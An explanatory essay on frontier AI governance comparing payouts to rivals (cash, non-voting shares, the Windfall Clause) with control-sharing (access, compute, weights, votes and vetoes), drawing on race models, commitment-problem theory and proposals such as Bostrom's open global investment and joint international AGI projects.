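# Whether sharing control of frontier AI creates safety and proliferation risks that payouts avoid

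## What rivals can be offered: money, use, means or a vote

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. Companies in the United States and China build most of them, and both governments regard the lead as a strategic advantage. A rival that sees itself losing the race to much more powerful systems may cut corners on safety to catch up, steal the leader's technology or attack its data centres. One way to prevent this is a bargain in which the likely winner promises its rivals part of what it stands to gain and they agree to hold back.

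Rivals can be promised a payout, which means money or company shares that carry no vote. They can also be promised control-sharing, which gives them either a formal part in decisions about frontier AI or the means to run or build it themselves. People who study such deals disagree about whether control-sharing creates dangers that payouts avoid, and whether the stability it brings is worth those dangers.

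Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, describes a trade in which the United States might give a competitor state narrow AI models useful mainly for defence, in return for a credible commitment to stop some high-risk development and not to steal. Justen doubts that this would be enough for the largest requests. If the United States wanted China to end its most advanced AI work, China could fear that the United States would accept the concession, keep full control of the new technology and give little in return. Governments may also have little to offer besides tax revenue if the gains from AI go mainly to companies.

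Either kind of bargain works by making defeat less painful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models this as a game between two states that each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (no advantage) to 1 (winner takes all). Racing carries a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that hurts both states. As W falls, a less severe catastrophe is enough to make a joint pause stable, meaning that neither state gains by breaking it alone.

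Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds something similar for companies. In Gan's model, three racing labs get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research. The race has two causes: each lab wants the commercial prize, and each bears only part of the risk it creates. Removing the contest for the prize before the other cause closes between 69 and more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, depending on how dangerous full speed is. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 44 to 65 percent of the gap. These numbers deserve some caution because Gan takes the main inputs from a scenario and sets the strength of the contest so that the labs race as fast as the scenario assumes, which nearly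 builds in a large role for the prize. Neither model distinguishes money from votes as a way of shrinking the prize.

The United States and China are nowhere near a deal of this size. In October 2026, VOA reported in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the two governments planned a channel for warning each other of dangerous AI incidents, and that President Trump did not want to share the American technological lead with China. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), by the blogger jacquesthibs, Trump said on 20 November, a day after meeting Xi Jinping, that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails". The Chinese record of the meeting adds little detail.

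### Resources, access and proceeds

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes three kinds of benefit that a leading AI state or company can share. It can share the resources needed to develop AI: computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of how to train models. It can share access to finished systems through an app, through an interface that lets other people's software send requests to the model, or by publishing the model for download. Or it can share financial proceeds, for instance through cash transfers, company shares or a global fund.

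Near the end they also suggest "sharing governance", by which they mean that developing countries should have a voice in the international agreements that will shape AI. They do not propose votes over anyone's frontier project.

Dennis and colleagues wrote mainly about low- and middle-income countries. They mention competitor states only briefly, as possible recipients of restricted and conditional sharing, and warn of greater political and security difficulties. Applying their scheme to rivals requires two changes. The first is to add a separate category for decision rights, meaning formal powers over development or use. The second is to split the access channel, which groups chat apps with downloadable models, because a provider can switch off a chat app but not a model that has already been downloaded.

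A model is stored as weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the system performs well. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate of $78 million for the computing used to train GPT-4, a 2023 model. But the weights are files, which are cheap to copy. Anyone who has them and enough chips can run and alter the model without asking its maker.

Compute means AI chips and the data centres that house them. Labs use the same chips to train new models, serve customers and do safety research, so using more for one leaves fewer for the others. Compute is also far more concentrated than talent or data could easily be, because the chips are very hard to make. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China 15 percent and the European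 Union 5 percent.

### A ladder of offers

With access and weights apart and decision rights added, the possible offers form a rough ladder.

| Offer | What the recipient can then do | Can the giver take it back? | What the recipient can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Buy anything that is for sale, AI included | Future payments, yes; past ones, hardly | Nothing |
| Non-voting equity | Collect a share of profits, or sell the shares | Only by seizing or freezing them | Almost nothing |
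| Access | Use the model within limits the owner sets | Yes, at any time | Nothing |
| Compute | Run models, and train them given skill and data | Cloud service, yes; chips delivered abroad, no | Nothing |
| Weights | Run, copy and alter the model on its own chips | No | Nothing |
| Votes | Take part in decisions | Only by changing or breaking the rules | Whatever its votes suffice to defeat |
| Veto | Hold out for better terms | Only by changing or breaking the rules | Every decision the veto covers |

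Money is mostly the safest offer, but as Dennis and colleagues point out, a recipient can spend it on AI resources or on access to AI systems. A payout can therefore buy compute if someone is willing to sell it, though American export controls on advanced chips limit that route for some buyers. Proposals for payouts range from pledges of windfall profits to shares in the winning firm, and either kind can leave the recipient without any say. In a summary of the GovAI report, Clare, Manning and Dennis concede that shared proceeds may do little for countries that want a part in developing AI.

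Companies already separate profit from power in this way. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, filed in 2026 to sell shares to the public. Its Class N shares, which strategic partners mostly hold, have no vote except where the law requires one, according to the International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. One share, held by the founders' company, carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Public investors share the other 49.9 percent however much stock they buy, according to Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO*. A separate trust elects most of the board. According to the filing, Class N shares generally become ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so copying this design would not guarantee that a non-voting stake stays non-voting.

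Access is the offer the owner can adjust most. According to Justen, the owner can supply a narrow model instead of a general one, or a model one to three generations behind its best. It can also filter the answers, monitor use in real time, slow the model down or cap the number of copies that run at once. Most importantly, it can cut the recipient off, which makes access safe for the owner to give but unattractive for the recipient to depend on. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that AI companies themselves could cut weaker states off from models, data or compute in a dispute over taxes or regulation.

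Rivals can be offered compute as a cloud service or as chips they hold themselves. A cloud provider keeps the machines in its own buildings, can reduce or end the service at will, and may be able to tell from the pattern of work whether a customer is training a large model. A supplier has no such control over chips on the recipient's territory, unless the hardware itself restricts what they can do. Justen considers an intermediate option, compute that can run existing models but not train new ones. Even unrestricted chips are not enough on their own to train a frontier model, which also takes data and expertise.

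With weights the giver loses its hold altogether. It can refuse to supply the next model, but it can't recall the last one.

Votes are harder to place on the ladder because so much depends on the rules around them. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a joint project of several countries in which votes are allocated according to investment. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, commonly means AI that can do most of what people can.) Justen also lists weaker "seats at the table", such as proposing tests for new models, joining an ethics working group or receiving regular updates, which give a rival a hearing but don't oblige the leader to act on what it says.

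### Means and decision rights

The last column of the table is nearly empty until the rows on votes. A state that receives the weights of a frontier model gains a great deal of power to act, but it can't prevent the leader from training a better model. A veto over the next training run would let a state hold up the project, provided the leader honours the veto, but wouldn't give it a model to run.

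Everyday talk of sharing control, and some of the literature, treats giving a rival the means and giving it a vote as the same thing. Justen separates benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly as it was, from power-sharing, which changes it. The examples of power-sharing are model weights, offensive military technology and veto authority over key decisions. That grouping makes sense for a diplomat working out how much power a concession gives up. It is less useful for judging what could go wrong, because weights and weapons can spread or leak, while a veto contains nothing to steal. Justen admits that the line between benefit-sharing and power-sharing is blurry, since a very lucrative payment that nobody can revoke starts to look like power-sharing too.

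Means, such as chips in a recipient's own data centre, work whether or not the giver keeps its word. Decision rights, such as a vote, are worth something only if whoever runs the machines obeys the result. In most proposals that is the host state, where the project's data centres and staff are located. This creates a commitment problem, in which a deal that would suit both sides fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it.

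Some engineering proposals would blur the distinction between use and possession. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that could hold a leading developer's model under another state's physical control. That state could use the model privately, and nobody could revoke that use, but it could not see inside the model. This arrangement falls somewhere between access to a model and possession of its weights on the ladder.

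### A right to stop and a right to proceed

Decision rights also include two separate kinds, the right to stop and the right to proceed. A right to stop lets its holder prevent or halt something, such as a training run or the release of a model. A right to proceed lets its holder make something happen over the objections of others. A party can hold either right without the other.

Suppose a proposal passes when it has at least a share q of all votes. A party with a share w can block it alone if w is greater than 1 − q, because everyone else together then falls short of q. The party can pass it alone if w is at least q. If q is two thirds, 34 percent of the votes is enough to block a proposal, and passing one takes 67 percent. If decisions must be unanimous, any party can block a proposal but none can pass one alone. Under a simple majority like the one at Anthropic, the founders' 50.1 percent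 lets them pass or block any proposal, however the other 49.9 percent is voted.

The effect of a veto depends on what happens while the parties disagree. If a large training run needs everyone's approval to start, any party can use its veto to block the run. But if the project continues until everyone agrees to halt it, a veto lets one party keep it going when all the others want it shut down. An agreement could avoid this by requiring everyone's approval to start but allowing any single party to order a halt.

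A state can be given the right to stop a training run without being given the means to carry one out. The hardware proposal includes chips that would block large training runs until several states had approved them, and a state could be one of the approvers without owning any chips or seeing the model's code. A right to proceed requires more, because someone has to supply the machines and staff, and a party with neither must rely on the host state to do the work.

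Sharing control of frontier AI is meant to give rivals a real say over it, so that they have less reason to race for it. One fear is that parties with votes or vetoes will delay an urgent safety decision. Another is that sharing access, compute or weights could lead to proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to parties that lacked them. A third is defection, or breaking the agreement for advantage, because each party that gains the means to build frontier AI could do so in secret.

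## The case for paying rivals and keeping control in few hands

Payouts appear to avoid all three dangers. A state that accepts a payment doesn't learn how to train a model, get a copy of the weights, or gain a vote. If tests show that a model is dangerous, the company that built it or the host state can shut it down without asking anyone abroad. The payer can also spread the money over many years and stop paying if the recipient breaks the deal.

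The argument is stronger if events move fast, because consulting a committee of rival states would slow decisions down. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, compares very rapid AI development to a military campaign, in which commanders must use their own judgement because rules can't be written quickly enough. He concludes that the AI company and its host government may need to work unusually closely together.

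Payouts could also be very large. Bostrom argues that if AI makes the world vastly richer, even a tiny share might cover nearly everything a person or country wants for its own use. But a large payout doesn't help with a state that cares about its rank. If China wants to be no weaker than the United States, a payment that leaves the United States further ahead won't satisfy it, however rich it makes China. Bostrom accepts that many actors care about rank, and that a promise of astronomical wealth may seem too unreal to calm anyone in the meantime.

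### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) worked out how a company could commit itself to a payout. A company that signs the clause promises to donate part of any profits so large that it could earn them only through a fundamental breakthrough in AI. It signs before any company has a serious prospect of earning such profits.

Signing early makes the promise cheap, since each company has only a small chance of ever having to pay. It also helps legally, because American courts generally judge a company's spending by what its managers could expect at the time. A promise with a small expected cost can therefore be lawful even if the eventual bill is enormous. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, the year investors valued the company at $100 million, and he later made more than $5.3 billion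 from them before tax.

The amount owed works like a progressive income tax, with a higher rate on each further slice of profit. The thresholds are shares of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, so they rise as the world economy grows. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, about 1.9 percent of a gross world product of $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

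| Slice of profit, as a share of gross world product | Profit in this slice | Rate | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent | $268 billion | 0 percent | $0 |
| 0.1 to 1 percent | $2,412 billion | 1 percent | $24.12 billion |
| 1 to 10 percent | $2,320 billion | 20 percent | $464 billion |
| Above 10 percent | $0 | 50 percent | $0 |
| Total | $5,000 billion | | $488.12 billion |

O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that, for a company with a 1 percent chance of reaching such profits, the expected cost at the time of signing is about $650 million. That is roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

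The rates never reach 100 percent, so a company always gains by earning more. O'Keefe and colleagues also want signatories to stay competitive with companies that refuse to sign. Both features make companies more likely to sign, but they leave most of the profit with the winner. In the example, the company keeps about 90 percent of its profit. Even if its profit reached 10 percent of gross world product, it would owe only about 18 percent of that profit. In the race model of Roussel and colleagues, payments on this scale would reduce the winner's advantage only slightly, so a payout meant to stop a race would probably have to be much larger.

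It would also need different recipients. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote the clause to benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to harms such as mass unemployment, and left open who would distribute the money. They do suggest that payments across borders could reduce hostile competition for the benefits of AI. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats sharing profits as a goal in its own right. The aims it describes, such as narrowing the gap between leading and lagging nations and helping workers who lose their jobs, don't require the recipients to have a vote.

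Governments could tax the profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that this might be better overall, but the clause needs only individual companies to agree, and its money can go abroad more easily than most tax revenue. They worry more about companies avoiding payment through loopholes, clever accounting or open refusal, and admit that good drafting can't prevent all of it. Dennis and colleagues add that passing the threshold could cost a company more than the goodwill from signing is worth, which would be a legal problem for managers who are supposed to maximise profit.

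### Open global investment

In Bostrom's model, one or more companies build AGI, people and governments around the world buy shares in them, and the host government sets the safety rules. Bostrom calls today's industry an imperfect version of this, since anyone can already buy shares in Alphabet or Meta. He offers the model as an option for comparison and says he doesn't hold it with very high conviction.

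Bostrom's most detailed example is a single American company, "AGI Corp". Foreign governments and their citizens could buy its shares, and he would encourage even strategic rivals to do so, perhaps up to a limit of 20 percent for any one country. The United States would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell. Wealthy and powerful people in many countries would then have a personal interest in protecting the company, and rival states could lawfully share in its success without stealing from or sabotaging it.

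Whether this counts as a payout depends on the kind of shares. Purely as an illustration, Bostrom describes three classes, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The other two classes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and the 1,000-vote shares could go to founders and other key parties.

Suppose that 98 of every 100 shares carry one vote each, the other two carry 1,000 each, and all receive the same profit. A country that owns 20 of the one-vote shares gets 20 percent of the profit but just under 1 percent of the votes (20 of 2,098). If every share carried one vote, the country would have 20 percent of the votes, and two such countries could block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority. Shareholders usually elect directors and leave training runs to management, so even a large stake does not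 directly give a say over the technology. But Bostrom would ideally spread votes widely as well as profits, so the model goes beyond a pure payout.

Bostrom says the offer is certainly not enough at present to make a rival give up its own programme, though it might make rivals race a little less urgently. He can imagine it being the deciding factor if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing to AGI carried an extreme risk of catastrophe.

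### Compared with Manhattan, CERN and Intelsat

Bostrom compares the model with three kinds of state-led project. One, a "Manhattan Project for AGI", would put the work under the American government and exclude about 96 percent of the world's population from ownership. Bostrom compares inequality of ownership using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has an equal share) to 1 (one person has everything). He gets about 0.96 for an American state project, even if every American has an equal stake, and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. The gap is small and depends on AGI Corp being as widely owned as shares in general, which is doubtful for a company whose founders and early investors hold large stakes. Bostrom also expects existing AI companies to resist his model less than a state takeover, and private investors could pay for it.

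A "CERN for AGI" would be a laboratory that many states run together, like the European centre for particle physics. Bostrom's main worry is security. Staff would come from all over the world, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, and it would be hard to stop them from taking ideas, code or models before anyone had made those models safe. Physicists at CERN have no comparable secret to protect. This is a direct argument for keeping control in few hands, because a joint laboratory gives people from many states access to the work, while shareholders don't need that access.

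Intelsat, an intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite network, comes closer to Bostrom's model. Members invested in it, earned a return and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. Bostrom prefers his own version because private investors can join and company law already exists, while a treaty takes years to negotiate. He also thinks American property law would protect foreign investors better than a treaty would. He grants that other governments might see an Intelsat for AGI as more legitimate and might dislike a company whose taxes go mainly to the United States.

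None of these projects would end competition by itself. The Soviet Union and other socialist states built Intersputnik as a rival to Intelsat. Bostrom says any of the models, including his own, would need further measures to leave only one AGI project in the world.

### Two veto points, and sometimes a third

When a reader asked what would stop a company from using AGI to take over the world, Bostrom replied that his model has two veto points. The company can decide not to develop or deploy a system it considers too risky, and the host government can block a system that fails its standards. A Manhattan-style project has only one, because the government is both builder and regulator.

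Bostrom counts only two parties, the company and the host government, because everyone else has to work through one of them or has power only at home. Foreign shareholders vote as part of the company. Foreign governments can ban a product from their own markets or lobby the US government. They can also sue in an American court if the company neglects a public purpose written into its charter. Neither group can directly halt a training run in the United States.

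If two brakes are safer than one, it isn't obvious why three would be worse. Bostrom himself describes a third in an appendix on protecting investors. To deter the American government from seizing the company, foreign countries could hold a remote off switch for its American data centres. Each country would regularly send a message signed with its own cryptographic key, and the data centres would run only while enough messages arrived. If nine countries held keys and four messages were required, any six countries could halt the data centres by staying silent, but five could not.

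The same appendix suggests keeping some data centres, and even model weights, abroad. Elsewhere Bostrom notes that a foreign government might, as a last resort, seize assets on its territory if the United States broke its promises. These measures would make the promise to investors more believable, but they would also give foreign states a collective veto and put weights within their reach. The proposal keeps the main safety advantages of a payout only if it leaves out these protections.

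### The American position in September 2026

The United States insists on keeping control of AI national. At a meeting of the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios ruled out American support for any "globalist scheme of control", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He urged governments to develop their own expertise and institutions, and to use international cooperation mainly to share good practice. At a summit in New Delhi in February, he had warned against "bureaucracies and centralised control", as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported.

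China's ambassador, Fu Cong, replied that certain major powers were trying to preserve their technological edge through monopoly. He called for open-source AI and said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. His complaint was about exclusion from the technology, and it's unclear that money would resolve it.

The heads of two American AI companies also wanted more international cooperation than their government did. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models and international reporting of serious incidents. A state could take part in all three measures without gaining a vote over anyone's training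 run.

The American government is more willing to spread the means of running AI, at least to its partners. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios told partner nations that American companies could build them large, independent AI infrastructure, and promised, "They build it; it's yours." He also recommended American open-source models for them to adapt at home. This is nearly the reverse of a payout, since the partners would get hardware that the United States can't easily take back, but no say over frontier AI.

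At home, the government relies largely on the companies. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

- The company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities during training and deployment, and tries to ensure that they don't hack other systems.
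- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- A committee of the company's board receives the results and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary. The government doesn't appoint the auditors, and the companies haven't agreed on a single testing method. Trump praised the companies' "self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*, though the accord leaves room for later laws. In Bostrom's terms, the accord may strengthen the company's veto, but it gives the host state no new power to block a model. This weakens the case for concentrated control, which depends on the company or the state being able and willing to stop in an emergency.

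### What the money can buy

Payouts may still carry a proliferation risk, because recipients can spend the money on AI. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing benefits can strengthen new competitors at the frontier, which may push every developer to test less and release sooner. They connect this risk with sharing that helps recipients build or use advanced AI, but cash has the same effect once a recipient spends it on chips, researchers or a rival programme.

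Dennis and colleagues cite a forecast that the computing for one leading training run may cost as much as $1 billion by 2027. A rival that received a tenth of the $488 billion in the Windfall Clause example could pay for nearly 50 such runs. The comparison is rough, since frontier training would presumably cost far more by the time any company made $5 trillion a year.

How much the money helps depends on what the recipient lacks. A large state that can finance its own programme but can't buy enough advanced chips because of export controls gains little from extra cash. A smaller state or a rival company may mainly lack money, and could use a payout to hire researchers, who bring their knowledge of how to train models.

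Payments under the Windfall Clause are less likely than shares to fund a rival during the race, because they begin only after a company has made huge profits, and by then the race may be over. A rival that bought shares in AGI Corp early could sell them as the price rose and put the proceeds into its own programme while the race was still on.

Selling shares can also expose a company's information. Bostrom mentions that publicly listed companies have to publish information that could help their competitors. The United States can already reduce this risk in defence companies by limiting foreign ownership or restricting foreign investors' votes and access to information. Similar limits on an AI company would make foreign investment closer to a pure payout, but less attractive to a rival that wanted influence.

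Whether payouts limit proliferation also depends on how the company earns its profits. It might earn a fortune by using its best systems privately, for instance to design drugs, but selling AI services around the world to fund the payout would give more users access to capable systems. Bostrom expects that the host government might restrict such sales for military reasons, reducing the profits available to share. Recipients would then have a financial reason to oppose sales restrictions or a pause in development, even when these were needed for safety. Without votes, they could lobby against such measures but not block them.

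### Safer payments and what they cost the recipient

A payer can reduce these risks by giving goods instead of cash. For poorer countries, Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with digital infrastructure and AI tools for narrow purposes such as healthcare and farming. For a rival, the payer could provide medicines. But recipients may value cash more than goods worth the same amount, so the payer might have to spend more to buy the same restraint. Goods also don't remove the risks completely, because a government that no longer has to buy medicines can spend the savings on AI.

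The payer can also attach conditions, such as audits, regular reports and a ban on large training runs, and stop paying if the recipient breaks them. But audits require the recipient to let a rival inspect some of its most sensitive facilities. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could also use such arrangements for coercion, by restricting technology that would otherwise have spread through trade and then offering to relax the restrictions in exchange for concessions. The threat to stop paying is also weakest when it matters most, because a state that thinks it is about to win the race may expect to gain far more from winning than it would lose in payments.

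Releasing the money in stages limits how much a rival can put into a sudden push for the lead. O'Keefe and colleagues include a small version of this, in which a company makes modest payments as it approaches windfall profits, showing that it intends to comply and testing whether the system works. But delay makes the payout worth less to the recipient. At O'Keefe and colleagues' 10 percent annual discount rate, $1 billion due in ten years is worth about $386 million today, before accounting for the chance that the payer breaks its promise.

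A developer can also release its models in stages, starting with an interface that limits what customers can do. That slows the spread of dangerous capability, but it probably also lowers profits and any payout that depends on them. A rival that accepted all these terms would give up its own programme and admit inspectors in exchange for income that comes late and that the payer can stop at will.

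## The case for giving rivals a vote

A leader that promises a payout during the race has to pay it afterwards, when it may be strong enough to refuse. Suppose a leading state promises a rival 30 percent of the gains from frontier AI if the rival gives up its own programme, and the rival sees a 20 percent chance that the leader will keep its word. The promise is then worth 6 percent of the gains to the rival (30 percent times 20 percent). If the rival has a 10 percent chance of winning the race and keeping everything, it does better by racing. Even if racing carries a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that leaves nothing to win (the level of risk in Roussel and colleagues' model), it is worth 8.5 percent of the gains.

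To match the value of racing at the same level of trust, the leader would have to raise its offer to 42.5 percent. It could instead make the original offer easier to believe. If the rival saw a 30 percent chance of payment, the 30 percent share would be worth 9 percent, slightly more than racing. The main argument for giving rivals a vote is that it would increase their trust in the offer.

These numbers are illustrative, and the comparison assumes that a rival values each extra percent of the gains equally. A government that would be nearly as content with 30 percent of the gains as with all of them should prefer a 20 percent chance of payment to an 8.5 percent chance of victory. So the argument is strongest for states that care about their rank, which are also the states least satisfied by money.

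### Why a winner might stop paying

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) uses the commitment problem to explain how two states can go to war even though they agree about which is stronger and know that war is wasteful. One of them is gaining strength. It would like to promise not to exploit its later position, but no higher authority can hold it to that promise. The other state may therefore attack while it still can. In Fearon's account, it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

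One of Fearon's examples is the outbreak of the First World War. German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power, partly because a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and destabilise Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russian leaders might have wished to promise restraint, but the promise wasn't worth making because Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive policy once Russia was stronger.

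In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) works out how large a shift in power has to be before bargaining fails. Suppose two states divide a benefit worth 1 each year, and a war would destroy 20 percent of it. The declining state has an even chance of winning a war now, so it can expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40 a year, from fighting. To keep the peace, the rising state has to offer at least that much. But after the shift, the rising state will never settle for less than it could get by fighting, so it can credibly offer only what is left of the benefit after it takes that amount.

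| Rising state's later chance of winning a war | What it could then get by fighting | Most it can credibly leave the other state |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 75 percent | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 95 percent | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 100 percent | 0.80 | 0.20 |

If the rising state's chance of winning goes above 75 percent, the declining state does better by fighting now, provided it cares enough about later years. More generally, bargaining between very patient states fails when D(1 − d) is greater than d, where D is the rise in one state's chance of winning and d is the share that war destroys. If war destroys 20 percent, bargaining fails when that chance rises by more than 25 percentage points.

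Even a state certain to win leaves its rival 0.20 in this example, because the winner also loses something by fighting. Advanced AI might also reduce that loss. If the winner could disarm its rival while losing only 2 percent of the benefit, it could credibly promise at most 0.02.

Whether AI could produce such a lopsided result is disputed. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, imagine that AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The first project to get there might automate more than 99 percent of the economy, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from catching up. They call this speculative and say it depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated the progress is. If progress is slower, or several states keep pace with one another, the shift may remain below Powell's threshold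 and an ordinary payout could be believable.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Even without war, the same fear could lead a rival to commit the theft and sabotage that a bargain is meant to prevent.

Powell also describes a commitment problem inside states, in which leaders may choose a war that leaves their country poorer if winning makes them more likely to stay in power. A payout could fail for a similar reason. A government that gave up the national AI programme might lose office, and money that arrived years later would be of little use to the people who signed the deal.

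### The reasons given for an international project

The best-developed proposals for shared control are meant to do more than make a deal credible. MacAskill and Hadshar, writing for the research organisation Forethought, mainly want to prevent any one country from controlling superintelligence. They point out that whoever builds AGI has to decide what principles it follows. If one government decides this alone and its leader has authoritarian ambitions, nobody else may be able to resist.

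They illustrate this with a calculation. Suppose each leader of a democracy has a 20 percent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If one leader is in charge, the risk is 20 percent. If four leaders are in charge and all would have to agree, the risk is 0.2 to the fourth power, or 0.16 percent.

This calculation treats the four leaders as independent. A reader, Ebenezer Dukakis, replied that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their political opponents at home, so failures in different democracies could be linked. Even a 5 percent chance that one authoritarian movement would take power in all four countries would make the risk about 30 times higher than calculated. The calculation also assumes that three unwilling members can stop the fourth, but they may not be able to if the fourth has the data centres. Another reader, damc4, doubted that governments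 would be safer than companies, because no democracy has had to cope with officials who could seize so much power so quickly.

A country that only receives payouts has no power to stop the host state from becoming a dictatorship. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill asks for governance with checks and balances that resists any drift towards dictatorship. This is a reason to share control, but not necessarily with rivals. MacAskill and Hadshar want a coalition of democracies. They would offer outsiders major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty, but are reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power. The states with the strongest motive to steal or attack would then depend largely on promises.

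Forethought's plan for a joint project is somewhat more open to China. It excludes Taiwan from the founding members to make Chinese participation more likely, and China could later buy voting shares. If China stayed outside but stopped training frontier models, it would receive part of a pool containing 10 percent of the project's equity. Qualifying countries would share half of the pool equally and the other half according to population. If every country qualified, China would get about 0.9 percent of the project's equity, which seems far too little to persuade it to give up a programme that its leaders think has a serious chance of winning.

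The plan could improve safety in other ways too. A project that pooled many countries' resources could build a larger lead, giving it more room to pause, and Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time during very rapid progress could be hugely valuable. Members would also agree not to train frontier models elsewhere, leaving fewer competitors to race against. The drawbacks Forethought lists are slow and poor decisions, weaker information security because more parties take part, and the danger of concentrating power in one project. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) suggests that most of the benefits would come from giving other countries influence over a few decisions and leaving daily management to the United States.

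Forethought argues that the United States might agree even to this because it needs its allies' help, including money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. The countries that make essential chip-making equipment could threaten to withhold it, or to supply China instead. Forethought admits that many of these threats look unlikely today but thinks governments would behave very differently if they believed AGI was close. This helps explain why allies might get votes. The case is weaker for a rival that supplies nothing the leader needs, although a rival can threaten to keep racing.

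In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies that would develop or buy advanced AI and give its members access. They suggest, more speculatively, that a neutral coalition with powerful technology of its own could calm a race between states. Falling behind would matter less because the winner would still face a capable third party. Membership could also be a reward for accepting stricter rules or limits on military AI. But Ho and colleagues are unsure whether the Collaborative could be powerful enough to calm a race without spreading dangerous systems, and they say it might have to exclude states that are likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes.

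Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) go furthest in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposing that a single secure facility alone be allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all training runs above a set amount of computing power everywhere else. The United States and China could champion it together, and any country could join. Hausenloy and colleagues see a core reason to join: states otherwise left out of the race would gain some influence over the direction of development and a share of the benefits.

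They concede that including everyone may conflict with security, so they propose that many countries take part in the ban but few in the most advanced research. They also suggest putting the facility somewhere neutral, such as Singapore, so neither of the main rivals would host it. They don't discuss whether governments could be persuaded to accept any of this.

### Have payers kept their promises?

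All three proposals assume that rivals want something firmer than a promise of money. Such promises have a mixed record, and no past case closely resembles a payout from the winner of an AI race.

In 1970 the UN General Assembly called on rich countries to give 0.7 percent of their national income in aid by the middle of the decade. In 2024 the main Western donors together gave 0.33 percent, and only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden reached the target. Britain wrote the target into law in 2015 but cut its aid to 0.5 percent in 2021 without repealing the law, and the countries that lost the money had no vote in the British parliament.

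But this is weak evidence about a bargain between rivals. The United States never accepted the target, and the recipients gave up nothing in return. A state that had stopped its AI programme, by contrast, could threaten to restart it, at least until it had fallen too far behind.

OpenAI made a promise much closer to a windfall payout. In 2019 it set up a company whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Anything beyond that would go to OpenAI's non-profit parent, whose mission was to benefit humanity. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary, uncapped shares. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company and a right to more shares if the price rises far enough.

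It's hard to say whether the Foundation lost by this. Under the old rules it might have received nothing for many years, while its new stake was worth a great deal immediately. But if AI became as profitable as the cap's designers had imagined, the old claim to everything above the cap would have been worth more. The people who set the new terms included the non-profit's board, which formally controlled the company, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have gone to court. The rest of humanity, for whose benefit OpenAI had made the promise, took no part in the talks.

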